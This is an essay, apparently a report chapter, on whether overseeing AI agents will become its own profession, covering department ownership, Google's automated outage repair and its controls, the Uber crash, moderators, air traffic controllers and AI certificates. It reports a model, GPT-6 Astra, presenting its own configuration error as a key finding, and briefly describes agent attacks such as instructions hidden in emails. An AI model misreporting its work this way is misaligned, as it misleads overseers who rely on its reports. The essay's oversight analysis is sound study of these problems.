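The toolmaker LangChain would divide the work among existing teams. Agent engineering "isn't a new job title" but a set of responsibilities, according to LangChain's *Agent Engineering* (2025). Software engineers trace why an agent used a particular tool, and platform engineers build the pauses in which a person can approve an action. Product managers define what the agent should do, and data scientists measure how reliably it does it. But less than three months earlier, the company had advertised for a "Senior Agent Engineer" at $160,000 to $200,000 a year. The job was to build agents with customers rather than oversee them, but the advertisement shows that a set of responsibilities can easily become a job title.

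Privacy specialists also have a claim, at least to AI governance, the wider task of setting and enforcing an organization's rules for using AI. Troester-Falk, in *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, points out that they have assessed risks, vetted suppliers and documented decisions for years. She cites a survey in which 68% of privacy professionals had taken on AI governance duties. But she would have security teams test whether attackers can manipulate a model, data scientists test for bias, and platform or engineering teams handle the technical controls on agents. Privacy staff often end up with such work only because nobody else has taken it on.

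Internal auditors could absorb a smaller share of agent oversight. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* includes audit among the functions involved in AI governance. Auditors normally check whether other departments' controls work, so they are more likely to audit the work of the retailer's overseer than to replace her.

### A skill for everyone

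A Goldman Sachs executive expects new recruits to manage a "virtual army" of AI from the moment they start (Hale, 2026, *Top Goldman Sachs executive says new workers will be managing 'virtual army'*). CNA described workers in Singapore who are already taking on this role. An executive's prediction is weak evidence, but the number of people using agents makes it plausible. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 43% of organizations reported that more than half their employees regularly used agents. A separate team could hardly follow all those agents closely, so the people using them will have to catch many of the mistakes.

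Singapore's government wants employers to prepare their staff to oversee agents. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* for organizations that use agents. Employers should tell users what an agent can do, which data it can reach and what users are responsible for, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. They should also consider training employees to oversee agents effectively. The framework recommends checking whether human approvals work, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. Those checks would be very important if thousands of untrained people were approving what agents do.

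AI has so far changed jobs more often than it has created them. SHRM, a human resources association, surveyed 1,908 HR staff in December 2025. Among those whose organizations had deployed AI, 39% reported that workers' responsibilities had shifted and 24% reported some new jobs or roles. The questions covered AI in general, though, and the same company could have seen both changes.

The comparison with spreadsheets is imperfect because an accountant who started using one already knew how to do the sums, while a recruit who manages agents from the first day may never have done the agents' work. A junior banker learns to recognize a bad financial model partly by building bad ones. CNA also asks how people will learn on the job.

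Managers may not be ready either. In a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry of about 1,600 people who lead recruitment and similar work, more than half planned to add autonomous agents to their teams in 2026. Only 22% thought their organizations' leaders could effectively manage teams of people and agents, according to People Managing People, a publication for managers.

### Six hundred wrongful refunds

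Abbott's theory that occupations compete to control problems is easiest to apply to a single failure. Suppose the retailer's agents refund 600 customers an average of $30 each for clearance items, which its policy excludes from refunds. Each refund is under $50, so none needs approval. Nobody notices until the end of the month, when the total looks high and the retailer has lost $18,000. Five departments could claim the problem, each with its own explanation and remedy.

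| Department | Likely diagnosis | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The agents had too much freedom to pay out money, or customers manipulated them | Reduce their permissions and give each agent its own account, so that staff can trace its actions |
| Reliability engineering | A new model or instruction changed the agents' behaviour, and no alert caught it | Reverse the change, add an alert for unusual refunds and hold a postmortem |
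| Legal and compliance | The company did not test or monitor the agents properly | Test and monitor them, and revise their instructions |
| Internal audit | The control on small refunds does not work | Check a sample of refunds regularly and report the results to senior management |
| Customer support | The agents misunderstood the returns policy | Clarify the policy and correct the agents' instructions |

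Security specialists could cite *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), in which 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. But a refund agent has to be able to issue refunds. Lowering its limit to $20 would reduce the loss without correcting the misunderstanding, and many legitimate refunds would have to wait for approval.

Reliability engineers might not notice that agents had issued wrong refunds, because none of the agents had crashed. They could set an alert for a sudden rise in refunds, but somebody else would have to tell them which refunds were wrong.

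The legal department's claim depends on who lost money. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), by Britain's consumer protection regulator, the CMA, lists processing refunds among the uses of agents. A business is as responsible for its agents' actions as for its employees', according to the passage quoted in Knights' *CMA publishes guidance on the use of agentic AI in consumer-facing businesses*. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* explains that the regulator expects companies to train, test and monitor agents and to correct problems promptly. But these duties exist to protect customers, and here the customers gained. The lawyers would have a much stronger claim if the agents had refused 600 refunds that the retailer owed.

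All five departments know what to do once somebody has noticed the failure, but none of them is responsible for checking every week whether ordinary refunds are correct. That task takes knowledge of both the returns policy and how the agents behave. A support manager knows that clearance items are excluded, but an engineer would not. The engineer would know that the supplier replaced the AI model on the third of the month, which the manager may not know.

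The support manager still has the best claim to oversee the agents. If human clerks had issued the 600 refunds, she would have had to explain them, and the regulator's comparison with employees suggests that replacing clerks with agents changes little. Advocates of the "agent manager" would hire one person who understands both the policy and the agents. The retailer could instead have the support manager and an engineer review fifty refunds together every Friday. That would be cheaper, and it would probably have caught the mistake within a week or two if someone made sure the meeting happened.

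### Who governs agents in 2026

Existing departments already govern most agents, but surveys disagree about which ones. For Baron's survey, the Cloud Security Alliance asked 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 who mainly decides how agents log in and what they can reach. Security led with 28%, followed by development or engineering (21%) and IT (19%). Only 9% named specialists in identity and access, whose whole job is deciding who may use which system, and another 9% reported no clear owner.

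Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026), based on another of the Alliance's surveys, puts security at 39%, IT at 32% and AI departments at 13%. The figure for AI departments matters most here because a separate occupation would most likely develop there. Both surveys were paid for by companies that sell software for controlling agents' access, which have an interest in making ownership look confused but no obvious reason to favour one department over another.

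Findings about who leads AI governance vary with the respondents and the question. Human resources professionals surveyed by SHRM reported that legal and compliance departments led it in 37% of organizations. EM360Tech's *Closing the AI Governance Gap* shows figures, apparently from the consultancy PwC, in which legal and compliance led "responsible AI" efforts in only 5%, and IT and engineering in 35%. In research by the privacy association IAPP, 67% placed the main responsibility for AI governance with privacy, according to AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*. People seem to see most clearly the part of the work that involves their own field.

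Most of these surveys cover AI in general, so they can't show who reads an agent's logs or stops the agent. They are better evidence that several departments have some role in overseeing AI than that any one of them has taken it over.

### Who answers when several departments share the work

Sharing the work could widen the accountability gap that advocates of agent managers want to close, and surveys support their concern. Asked whom their organizations hold responsible when an agent does something unintended, 28% of Baron's respondents named security or IT, 25% development or engineering, and 18% business or product owners, while 15% were unsure, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). In a VentureBeat survey of 573 professionals that June, 17% said no role was formally accountable for AI across the organization, according to Enterprise DNA, a training and consulting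 firm.

Two competent departments can also neglect a duty that is split between them. Many organizations assumed that their lawyers would track new state laws on AI in employment and that human resources would apply them. Yet 57% of human resources professionals in the affected states didn't know the laws existed, according to People Managing People's *Data Shows Most HR Leaders in Regulated States Don’t Know the Laws*.

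But a company can split the work among departments and still hold one person accountable. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026), from a firm that audits companies' AI governance, recommends that one executive remain ultimately accountable while security, legal, engineering and other departments contribute their expertise. People Managing People would also require a named person to answer for each agent's output, and would bar the use of any agent without one. Singapore's framework similarly ties agents to a supervising person or department, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. At the retailer, the support manager could answer for the refund agents and the head of IT for the company's overall use of agents, without either having to belong to a new profession.

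This meets the objection in principle, though giving the person named in the register time and authority is harder than writing down the name. Schellman also warns that executives who choose an AI product have a reason to see its risks as small. The head of IT made that choice in 42% of the organizations Schellman surveyed. The support manager would have the same conflict of interest if the agents had cut her wage bill.

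Cooperation between departments may also be hard to sustain. Deloitte found that companies succeeding with agents bring IT, legal, compliance and business leaders together to set policies and monitor performance, though these companies may simply be better managed. In another Deloitte survey, only 11% of technology leaders considered legal, compliance and risk departments critical to their objectives.

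### What absorption predicts

If existing jobs absorb agent oversight, an overseer's career will stay within her original field. Someone overseeing a retailer's refund agents will next become head of customer support, and a hospital that needs an overseer for its scheduling agents will promote a scheduler. If oversight becomes a separate profession, the retailer's overseer could apply for the hospital job, because her knowledge of agents would matter more than knowledge of hospitals.

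Employers would add agent oversight to the duties of security engineers and support managers, and established associations would teach it to their members. The IAPP already certifies "AI Governance Professionals", and SHRM sells a credential in AI for human resources staff. When an agent failed, the company would call whichever team had handled that kind of failure before the company used agents.

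Budgets should show whether specialists or ordinary employees are absorbing the work. If specialists are, spending on agent oversight will appear in the security and reliability departments. If oversight is becoming a general skill, evidence of it may appear only in the training budget and in employees' performance reviews.

Existing departments are in charge of agent oversight in 2026, which fits both absorption and a separate profession. The IAPP found that companies usually start AI governance by assigning it to current staff, then hire senior managers for it, often from fields such as privacy. Agent oversight could follow the same path, with absorption as its first stage. The companies with the most agents will probably create dedicated posts first. It will be worth watching whether they fill them with support managers and security engineers who later return to their old fields, or with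 people who have only ever overseen agents.

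## The case that no profession will form

Agent oversight could also fail to become a profession if software does most of it, or if companies keep human overseers but give them low pay and no authority. In either case, few people would build a career on overseeing agents.

### Agents that repair outages

Google already lets software handle some outages that once required an engineer. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an agent called AI Operator that responds first to alerts. It runs several investigations at once, guided by examples of how engineers handled similar outages, and then picks a repair, such as diverting traffic away from failing machines. An engineer must approve critical operations, but AI Operator handles minor incidents without approval. If the alert doesn't clear after the repair, it investigates again. When it can't find the cause, or the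 problem is outside its limits, it passes the case to an engineer with a record of its investigation.

Google ranks automation by how much of this work a person still does.

| Level | Who investigates | Who approves the repair | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Software | Person | Person |
| 2 | Software | Person | Software |
| 3 | Software | Software, in well-defined cases | Software |
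| 4 | Software | Software, even in unfamiliar cases | Software |

AI Operator works at level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents. Agents start at level 2 and move up only for particular kinds of incident, after their repairs have matched expert-confirmed repairs often enough.

AI Operator also can't change Google's systems directly. It sends each repair to a separate program, which checks that the repair concerns an open incident and doesn't clash with another repair. The program also rehearses the repair without changing anything. If the risk looks unusually high, it lowers the request to level 2 and refers it to an engineer. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause every agent's repairs at once or withdraw level 3 permissions everywhere.

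### Who reviews whom

An engineer used to diagnose an outage, choose the repair and carry it out. In Google's system, one model proposes a repair, a program checks it, and a second model later grades the first model's reasoning. In one case AI Operator misdiagnosed an outage, and the grading model wrote a critique and filed a bug report with a plan for fixing the agent. Engineers see the critical repairs, the cases that AI Operator can't solve, and a sample of incidents that they label by hand to keep the grading accurate.

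Papapanagiotou and colleagues think people have to step back in this way. They expect agents to increase the volume of new code four to ten times, and argue that engineers who tried to read it line by line would tire and start to rubber-stamp it. They would rather have engineers approve designs and policies before an agent writes anything. They also think it is counterproductive to artificially preserve engineers' manual repair skills. Zelesko took a softer line, arguing that AI could teach engineers how the systems work.

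Monitoring software could greatly reduce the number of overseers a company needs. Suppose the retailer's forty agents each take 100 actions a day. At a minute per action, reviewing all 4,000 would take about 67 hours, a day's work for more than eight people. If a monitoring program refers only one action in a hundred to an overseer, she has 40 minutes of work. But if the retailer expands to 400 agents, she has 400 actions to review, which takes nearly seven hours, so the job is full time again. Whether software eliminates the job therefore depends on whether monitors improve faster than companies add agents.

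Monitors may not be that selective for some time. In the simulated-day experiment, the screening model escalated 10 of 18 actions, though that day contained far more overreach than a normal one would.

Google's published results are also stronger for investigating outages than for repairing them. A tool that suggests a likely cause cut the average time to contain an outage by 10% in a controlled comparison, and dashboards that gather evidence cut it by about 44% for the incidents they cover. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often its repairs were right.

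Outages are also well suited to automation because an alert usually clears when the repair works. There is no similar signal when an agent makes a fair decision about a refund, so software that checks those decisions would need another source of correct answers. For now, that means people who know the returns policy.

### How fast the software is improving

Reliability engineering and computer security each took a decade or more to become established occupations. If models improve quickly enough, software may take over the routine parts of agent oversight before people agree on what the job is.

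The best evidence for such speed comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving them on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

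Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The estimate also rests on benchmark scores, and METR is uncertain to what extent faster progress on benchmarks carries over to less well-specified tasks, such as monitoring whether refunds are fair rather than whether they exceed $50.

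In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks that its own employees do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any of the tasks. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. That is troubling for a company that wants one model to judge another's decisions, especially if both come from the same supplier.

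*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier pilot of the test, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An overseer has to notice mistakes like this, where the work looks complete but the conclusion is wrong.

Automation could still come soon despite the Epoch result. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because a model could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the remaining tasks are the ones AI still fails. The best model met an average of 65% of the graders' criteria in October and 82% in November. If the two rounds are comparable, models are quickly approaching the full standard. But Hong and colleagues point out that work scoring 65% still fails, and that a person has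 to find and fix each mistake in it. Until models reach the full standard, they may create about as much work in checking as they save.

Automation can raise a job's standing, as it did for Google's reliability engineers. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect this to happen again as engineers move from running systems to designing the limits agents act within.

Reliability engineers gained from automation because they wrote it. If engineers build the monitors for the retailer's agents, they may gain standing while the overseer is left to review only the cases the monitors flag.

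### The driver in the Uber

Companies may also keep human overseers so that a person can take the blame. They would then have little reason to train these overseers well or give them much power.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was in control and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

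The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as several other things, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, Fortune (2019) reported from the NTSB's findings. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking and relied on the driver instead. Five months before the crash, it had cut the test drivers in each car from two to one, and the team running the tests had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff, according to Streetsblog.

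The authorities said Vasquez was looking down at a television show on a phone. But her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone.

The NTSB concluded that Vasquez's failure to watch the road was the main cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers as contributing factors, along with the state's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* quotes a prosecutor telling the court that she had "one job and one job only".

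### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people and automated systems share control, had already used the crash as an example of a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame, protecting the technology and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. This can happen by accident as well as by design, because the operator is more visible than the decisions that limited her control.

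Elish's main historical example is Three Mile Island, where the operators shut off the pumps that were cooling the core. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she complains that the headlines drew attention away from designers who had given the operators misleading instruments, and from managers who had ignored a recurring fault and cut corners on testing valves.

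The Uber case fits this idea only partly. Vasquez could have braked, and a driver who was watching the road probably would have. But she had no say over how many people were in the car, whether its emergency brakes were on, or what the software could recognize. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

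The blame that fell on Vasquez didn't protect Uber completely either. Arizona's governor banned the company from testing there, and it pulled its cars out of the state. An overseer may shield a company from prosecution without preventing it from losing business.

The same thing could happen to overseers of AI agents without anyone intending it. Suppose the retailer expects its overseer to clear 400 refund requests a day and scores her on speed. If a ring of fraudsters gets 30 refunds past her, the log will show her name beside every approval, but not the quota or the fact that the engineers ignored her request for a warning when several refunds go to one address.

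Another reason safety drivers had poor career prospects is that self-driving car companies were paying them to help make drivers unnecessary. Some robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. A company that treats human overseers of agents as a temporary precaution will have just as little interest in developing their careers.

### Content moderators

Social media content moderators are a less dramatic precedent but perhaps a closer one. When software or a user flags a post, a moderator compares it with the platform's written policy and decides whether to remove it. The retailer's overseer does much the same when she compares a refund request with an order.

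Platforms hire many of their moderators through contractors, often in countries with low wages. In the United States, contractors have paid some moderators around $15 an hour. Supervisors score moderators on how often their decisions match an auditor's, and moderators have little say over the policy they apply. Some spend their shifts looking at killings and child abuse. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

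Content moderators' experience weakens the hopeful lesson of reliability engineering. Software took over much of the easy moderation, such as removing spam and copies of known images, and left people with harder cases that may depend on slang, irony or local politics. These cases needed more judgement, yet moderators' standing hardly improved. Moderators controlled neither the software, which engineers owned, nor the rules, which policy staff owned.

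Companies can also move this work easily. A platform can send a flagged post to a contractor on another continent in a second, and the retailer could do the same with a refund request. A newcomer can learn a returns policy in a week or two, so an overseer who only applies it has little bargaining power.

### Why air traffic controllers did better

People who monitor a system and intervene can have good pay and authority. Air traffic controllers watch screens, keep aircraft apart and step in when something goes wrong, and they have a well-paid career with a strong union.

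| | Content moderators | Safety drivers | US air traffic controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Usually weeks | Usually weeks | Months at a federal academy, then often years at one facility |
| Pay | Often low and hourly | Modest, usually hourly | Typically well over $100,000 a year once qualified |
| Unions | Few, though some moderators have organized | Few | One strong national union |
| Authority | Can remove a post under rules that others write | Can take control of one car | Can give pilots instructions that they must normally follow |
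| Visibility of failure | Low, because errors are scattered among millions of posts | High after a crash, otherwise low | High, because radar records aircraft that come too close |

The difference in pay comes mostly from the other differences between the jobs. An employer can replace a content moderator within weeks, but replacing an air traffic controller takes much longer because the new controller has to learn the runways, routes and traffic of a particular facility.

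Long training gave air traffic controllers bargaining power, but President Reagan still fired more than 11,000 of them when their union went on strike in 1981. The union also lost its right to represent controllers. The government then needed years to rebuild the workforce. The new controllers formed another union in 1987, and the job kept its pay and standing. If the government could have filled those posts with people trained for a few weeks, the occupation might have recovered much less.

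Authority matters at least as much as training. An air traffic controller directs traffic throughout her shift, and pilots are used to obeying her. A safety driver has to stay alert for automation failures through hours when she may have nothing to do, and when she does act, she has authority over only one car. Content moderators make decisions constantly, but only about single posts. A controller can also slow the traffic entering her airspace when there is too much to handle safely, whereas a moderator whose queue is too long usually has to work faster.

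Visible failure helps only in combination with the other two. The Tempe crash made news around the world but brought safety drivers no new standing. By contrast, when two aircraft come too close, the record can show both that the controller made a mistake and that she was handling too many flights. Her employer, the Federal Aviation Administration, can't easily dismiss evidence of overload, because safety is central to its job. A retailer that learns its overseer has too many requests might simply let its AI agents issue larger refunds without approval.

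On these measures, the retailer's overseer could resemble either a controller or a moderator. Her powers are more like a controller's, because she decides what the agents may do and can cut off their access to the payment system. If the retailer gave those decisions to its engineers and left her only the queue of approvals, her job would be much more like a moderator's.

Companies with many agents have an obvious reason to split the work between a few well-paid engineers, who would design monitors and set permissions, and contractors, who would clear the cases that the monitors pass on. The engineers would belong to an existing discipline, and the contractors would have little prospect of a career. Salesforce's well-paid agent manager jobs are evidence that at least one large company wants better oversight jobs than that, although Salesforce also sells agents.

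## Whether the knowledge is settled enough to teach and certify

Overseers of agents would be harder to replace than content moderators if their work took years to learn and an examination could test it. The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored a National Research Council study of whether security specialists were ready to become a profession. The resulting report, *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013), argued that security covered too many kinds of work to be one profession. It also argued that technologies and threats were changing too fast for the rigid rules that professions usually impose.

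### The committee's tests

The committee advised professionalizing only those security jobs that met two conditions. The job had to be well defined, with stable skills, duties and boundaries, a clear career ladder, and agreed ethical standards. There also had to be credible evidence of a workforce problem, such as poor skills, doubts about who was a legitimate practitioner, or concerns about accountability.

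Even then, the benefits had to outweigh three risks.

- Supply: each new requirement keeps some people out, and employers were already short of security staff.
- False certainty: a credential gives an employer information about a candidate, but it may also make the employer too confident that the holder is the best person for the job.
- Obsolescence and ossification: a standard may be out of date by the time everyone agrees on it, and people who have met it may stop developing their skills.

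Certification could entrench outdated practices in agent oversight. If overseers had learned to approve every action by hand for a 2024 exam, those who passed might have been slow to adopt a screening model like the one in the simulated-day experiment.

The committee suggested encouraging credentials instead of requiring them, at least at first. Security certificates have still multiplied since then. More than 100,000 people have earned CISM, a certificate for security managers, since 2002, according to ISACA's *CISM has been earned by more than 100,000 information security professionals*. The Defense Department, which already required certificates for many posts, approved CISM under its newer rules in 2024. Britain added chartered titles. But neither country licensed the whole field, and security remains a group of related jobs with separate credentials. Nobody knows whether stricter rules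 would have produced better specialists.

### Skills that outlast a model

Agent oversight only partly meets the test of stable skills, because some of what an overseer needs to know is much older than agents and some changes with every model.

| Topic | What lasts | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Give an agent only the access its task requires | How agents log in and prove their identity |
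| Reversibility | Check an action more strictly if nobody can undo it | Which actions a new tool makes possible |
| Incident command | Put one person in charge of the response while others make repairs | Which controls stop a particular agent |
| Sampling | A small random sample will often miss a rare error | Which errors a model tends to make |
| Human attention | People who approve mostly harmless requests stop looking closely | How many requests the monitoring software passes on |

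An overseer can work out how much sampling she needs without knowing anything about the model. If a share *p* of refunds is wrong and she checks *n* refunds at random, then

chance of seeing at least one wrong refund = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose she checks fifty refunds a week. If 2% of all refunds are wrong, she has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. If 0.5% are wrong, her chance falls to 22%, and she would have to check about 600 to raise it to 95%. The calculation still works after the supplier replaces the model, although the error rate may change. It assumes that she recognizes a wrong refund, which requires knowing the returns policy.

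Federal guidance on AI agents that overstep their limits draws heavily on older knowledge. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies recommend limiting each agent's access to what its task requires, rehearsing emergencies, agreeing in advance on how to rate an incident's severity, and building ways to stop an agent quickly. Security engineers have taught versions of all these for decades. The agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing how organizations carry them out.

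Syllabuses give some idea of how fast the rest is changing. When IAPP, the privacy association, first published one for its AI governance certificate, it planned to review the syllabus every six months. By the time of its *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025), it had switched to yearly reviews, which may mean the subject is becoming more stable. But IAPP added material to the exam in February 2026, and the exam deals largely with laws and governance frameworks, which probably change more slowly than agents do.

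People who already hold certificates are finding it hard to keep up. Shepherd (2026), in *Inside ISACA’s race to help its members stay current*, reported that security and governance specialists at ISACA's 2026 European conference were having to move faster than ever to stay current.

### What an overseer could study

The most finished text on agent security is a list of ten risks from OWASP, an open community best known for its list of common website weaknesses. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 people contributed to the agent list over more than a year, and its reviewers included representatives of NIST and the European Commission.

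One risk is behaviour hijacking, in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do, perhaps by hiding an instruction in a customer's email. Another is tool misuse, in which an attacker might persuade a refund agent to issue dozens of small refunds, each of which it has permission to make. A third is identity and privilege abuse, such as using the agent's login to read payment records. OWASP also offers FinBot, a practice application where people can test their skills at securing agents without endangering a real company.

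The list would help the retailer's overseer decide which permissions to remove, but attacks are only part of her job. The agents refunded 600 clearance items because they misinterpreted a policy, not because anyone attacked them. An overseer who had memorized all ten risks might still have missed the error.

NIST has published a good deal about agents in 2026, but much of it is preliminary. In February it launched an initiative to encourage industry standards for agents, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity (NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). In late October its staff were still setting out principles for identifying agents in a series of blog posts, the second of which was *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*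 still listed its planned security controls for agents as proposals. On 9 November NIST released a draft classification of attacks on agents and invited comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

Even the vocabulary is unsettled. In September an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so NIST's autumn documents refer to "SI agents". A student using both these documents and OWASP's list would have to learn two names for the same thing.

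Enough is known to teach a good course in agent oversight, if the teacher concentrates on lasting principles and treats current tools as examples. A detailed exam on how agents behave would need frequent rewriting.

### Duties, careers and ethics

Agent oversight does not have stable duties or boundaries. After more than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed AI incidents at a NIST workshop in May 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters to clarify. The boundaries of AI governance are just as loose. IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) lists data scientists, AI project managers and social scientists among the people its certificate is for.

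ISACA's newest certificate, in AI risk, is open to holders of any of 25 existing certifications. SecurityBrief UK sees this as a sign that more existing jobs are absorbing AI risk oversight. *Who AAIR Is For and When It's the Right Credential*, part of ISACA's marketing, argues instead that general risk staff can't absorb this work indefinitely without specialist knowledge. That may prove true, but ISACA sells the specialist certificate, and it still requires applicants to qualify in an older field first.

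There is no career ladder yet either. The Salesforce and Weekday advertisements asked for years of experience in other fields. A career ladder would need junior posts where people could learn to oversee agents, and a recognized route from those posts to senior ones.

People who oversee AI agents have no code of ethics of their own, only those of other bodies they may belong to. ISACA makes holders of its AI audit certificate follow its code of ethics, but it wrote that code for its members in general. An overseer needs guidance on more specific problems, such as whether to stop a profitable agent when her manager wants it to continue. The chief executive of Sondera praised OWASP's list as the first true code of conduct for "digital employees", but he meant the agents, not their overseers.

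The evidence of deficiencies is stronger. In ISACA's 2026 poll of people who work in fields such as security, audit and risk, 59% didn't know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system during a security incident (Sims, *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk certification for practitioners*). ISACA publicized the figure while launching a certificate, but it fits Wu and colleagues' independent finding that few developers log or audit what their agents do.

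Employers are responsible for some of these deficiencies. If a company has never tested its off switch, its staff can't know how long the switch takes to work, however well they did on an exam. A certificate would help most where an overseer has the controls she needs but doesn't know how to use them.

### What the certificates test

Certification bodies began offering AI credentials before the field had settled. IAPP held its first AI governance exam in April 2024 (Training Camp's *What Is AIGP?*). ISACA introduced an AI certificate for auditors in May 2025. It added one for security managers that August (ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management*) and one for risk specialists in April 2026 (ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals*). CompTIA, which certifies many people early in their IT careers, launched its own in February 2026 (CompTIA's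 *SecAI+*).

| Certificate | Main subjects | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Professional, AIGP (IAPP) | How AI works, its effects, laws and governance frameworks | Anyone |
| Advanced in AI Audit, AAIA (ISACA) | Governance and risk, AI operations, auditing tools | Holders of ISACA's audit certificate or an approved audit or accounting qualification |
| Advanced in AI Security Management, AAISM (ISACA) | Governance, risk management, technologies and controls | Holders of CISM or CISSP |
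| Advanced in AI Risk, AAIR (ISACA) | Governance, risk over an AI system's life, running a risk programme | People with experience in IT risk or advisory work and one of 25 certifications |
| SecAI+ (CompTIA) | Securing AI systems (40%), using AI in security (24%), governance (19%), basic concepts (17%) | Anyone, though CompTIA recommends at least two years in security |

ISC2 expects to offer its first AI security certificate in early 2027 and wants 3,000 volunteers for a pilot exam (Poireault, 2026, *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*). *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026) lists three AI exams from GIAC, another security certification body. Judging by its title, Certiprof's certificate for "AI agent managers" comes closest to the overseer's job, but Certiprof has less standing with security employers than ISACA or CompTIA.

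Few people seem to hold these certificates so far. Tech Jack Solutions' *IAPP AIGP Certification*, a promotional guide, puts the number of AIGP holders at about 4,000, a small fraction of the number of CISSP holders. There are no reliable totals for the other four.

None of the five exams puts a candidate in charge of a running agent. IAPP's has 100 multiple-choice questions, about 30% of them based on scenarios. The AI risk exam has 90 questions, and its syllabus includes ownership and oversight of AI, according to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIR exam?*. CompTIA's is the closest to a practical test, because some of its questions require the candidate to carry out a task. But candidates get 60 minutes for up to 60 questions, which leaves little time to investigate anything. Someone could pass any of these exams without ever having stopped an agent, so an employer who relied on one to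 choose an overseer would risk being wrongly certain that the person could do the job.

The 2013 committee didn't examine how to assess performance either, because nobody raised it at the workshops. Overseers could take a practical test, as reactor operators do. An examiner would give each candidate a recorded day of agent actions, some of which overreach, and score her on how many of those she stopped and how many harmless actions she blocked by mistake. Salerno and colleagues' experiment suggests such a test is feasible. The examiner would need new recordings whenever models began to fail in new ways.

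The certification bodies try to keep their certificates from going out of date. Holders of ISACA's audit certificate must complete ten hours of AI training a year (ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*), and CompTIA expects to retire its exam about three years after launch. But the retailer's agents may run on several models over those three years.

The entry rules also create a supply problem. The support manager, who has the best claim to oversee the refund agents, couldn't earn any of ISACA's three certificates without first qualifying in another field. If the retailer required one, it might hire an auditor who didn't know its returns policy.

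### The license that few software engineers wanted

Texas became the first American state to license software engineers in 1998, but they had no exam in their own subject until 2013. Three engineering societies and the Texas licensing board developed it with NCEES, the council that runs engineers' licensing exams.

Few people took the software engineering PE exam. In April 2017 it drew 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 37 for agricultural and biological engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES reviews any exam that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. It had given the software exam five times, to a total of 81 candidates, when it announced in 2018 that it would drop the exam after April 2019.

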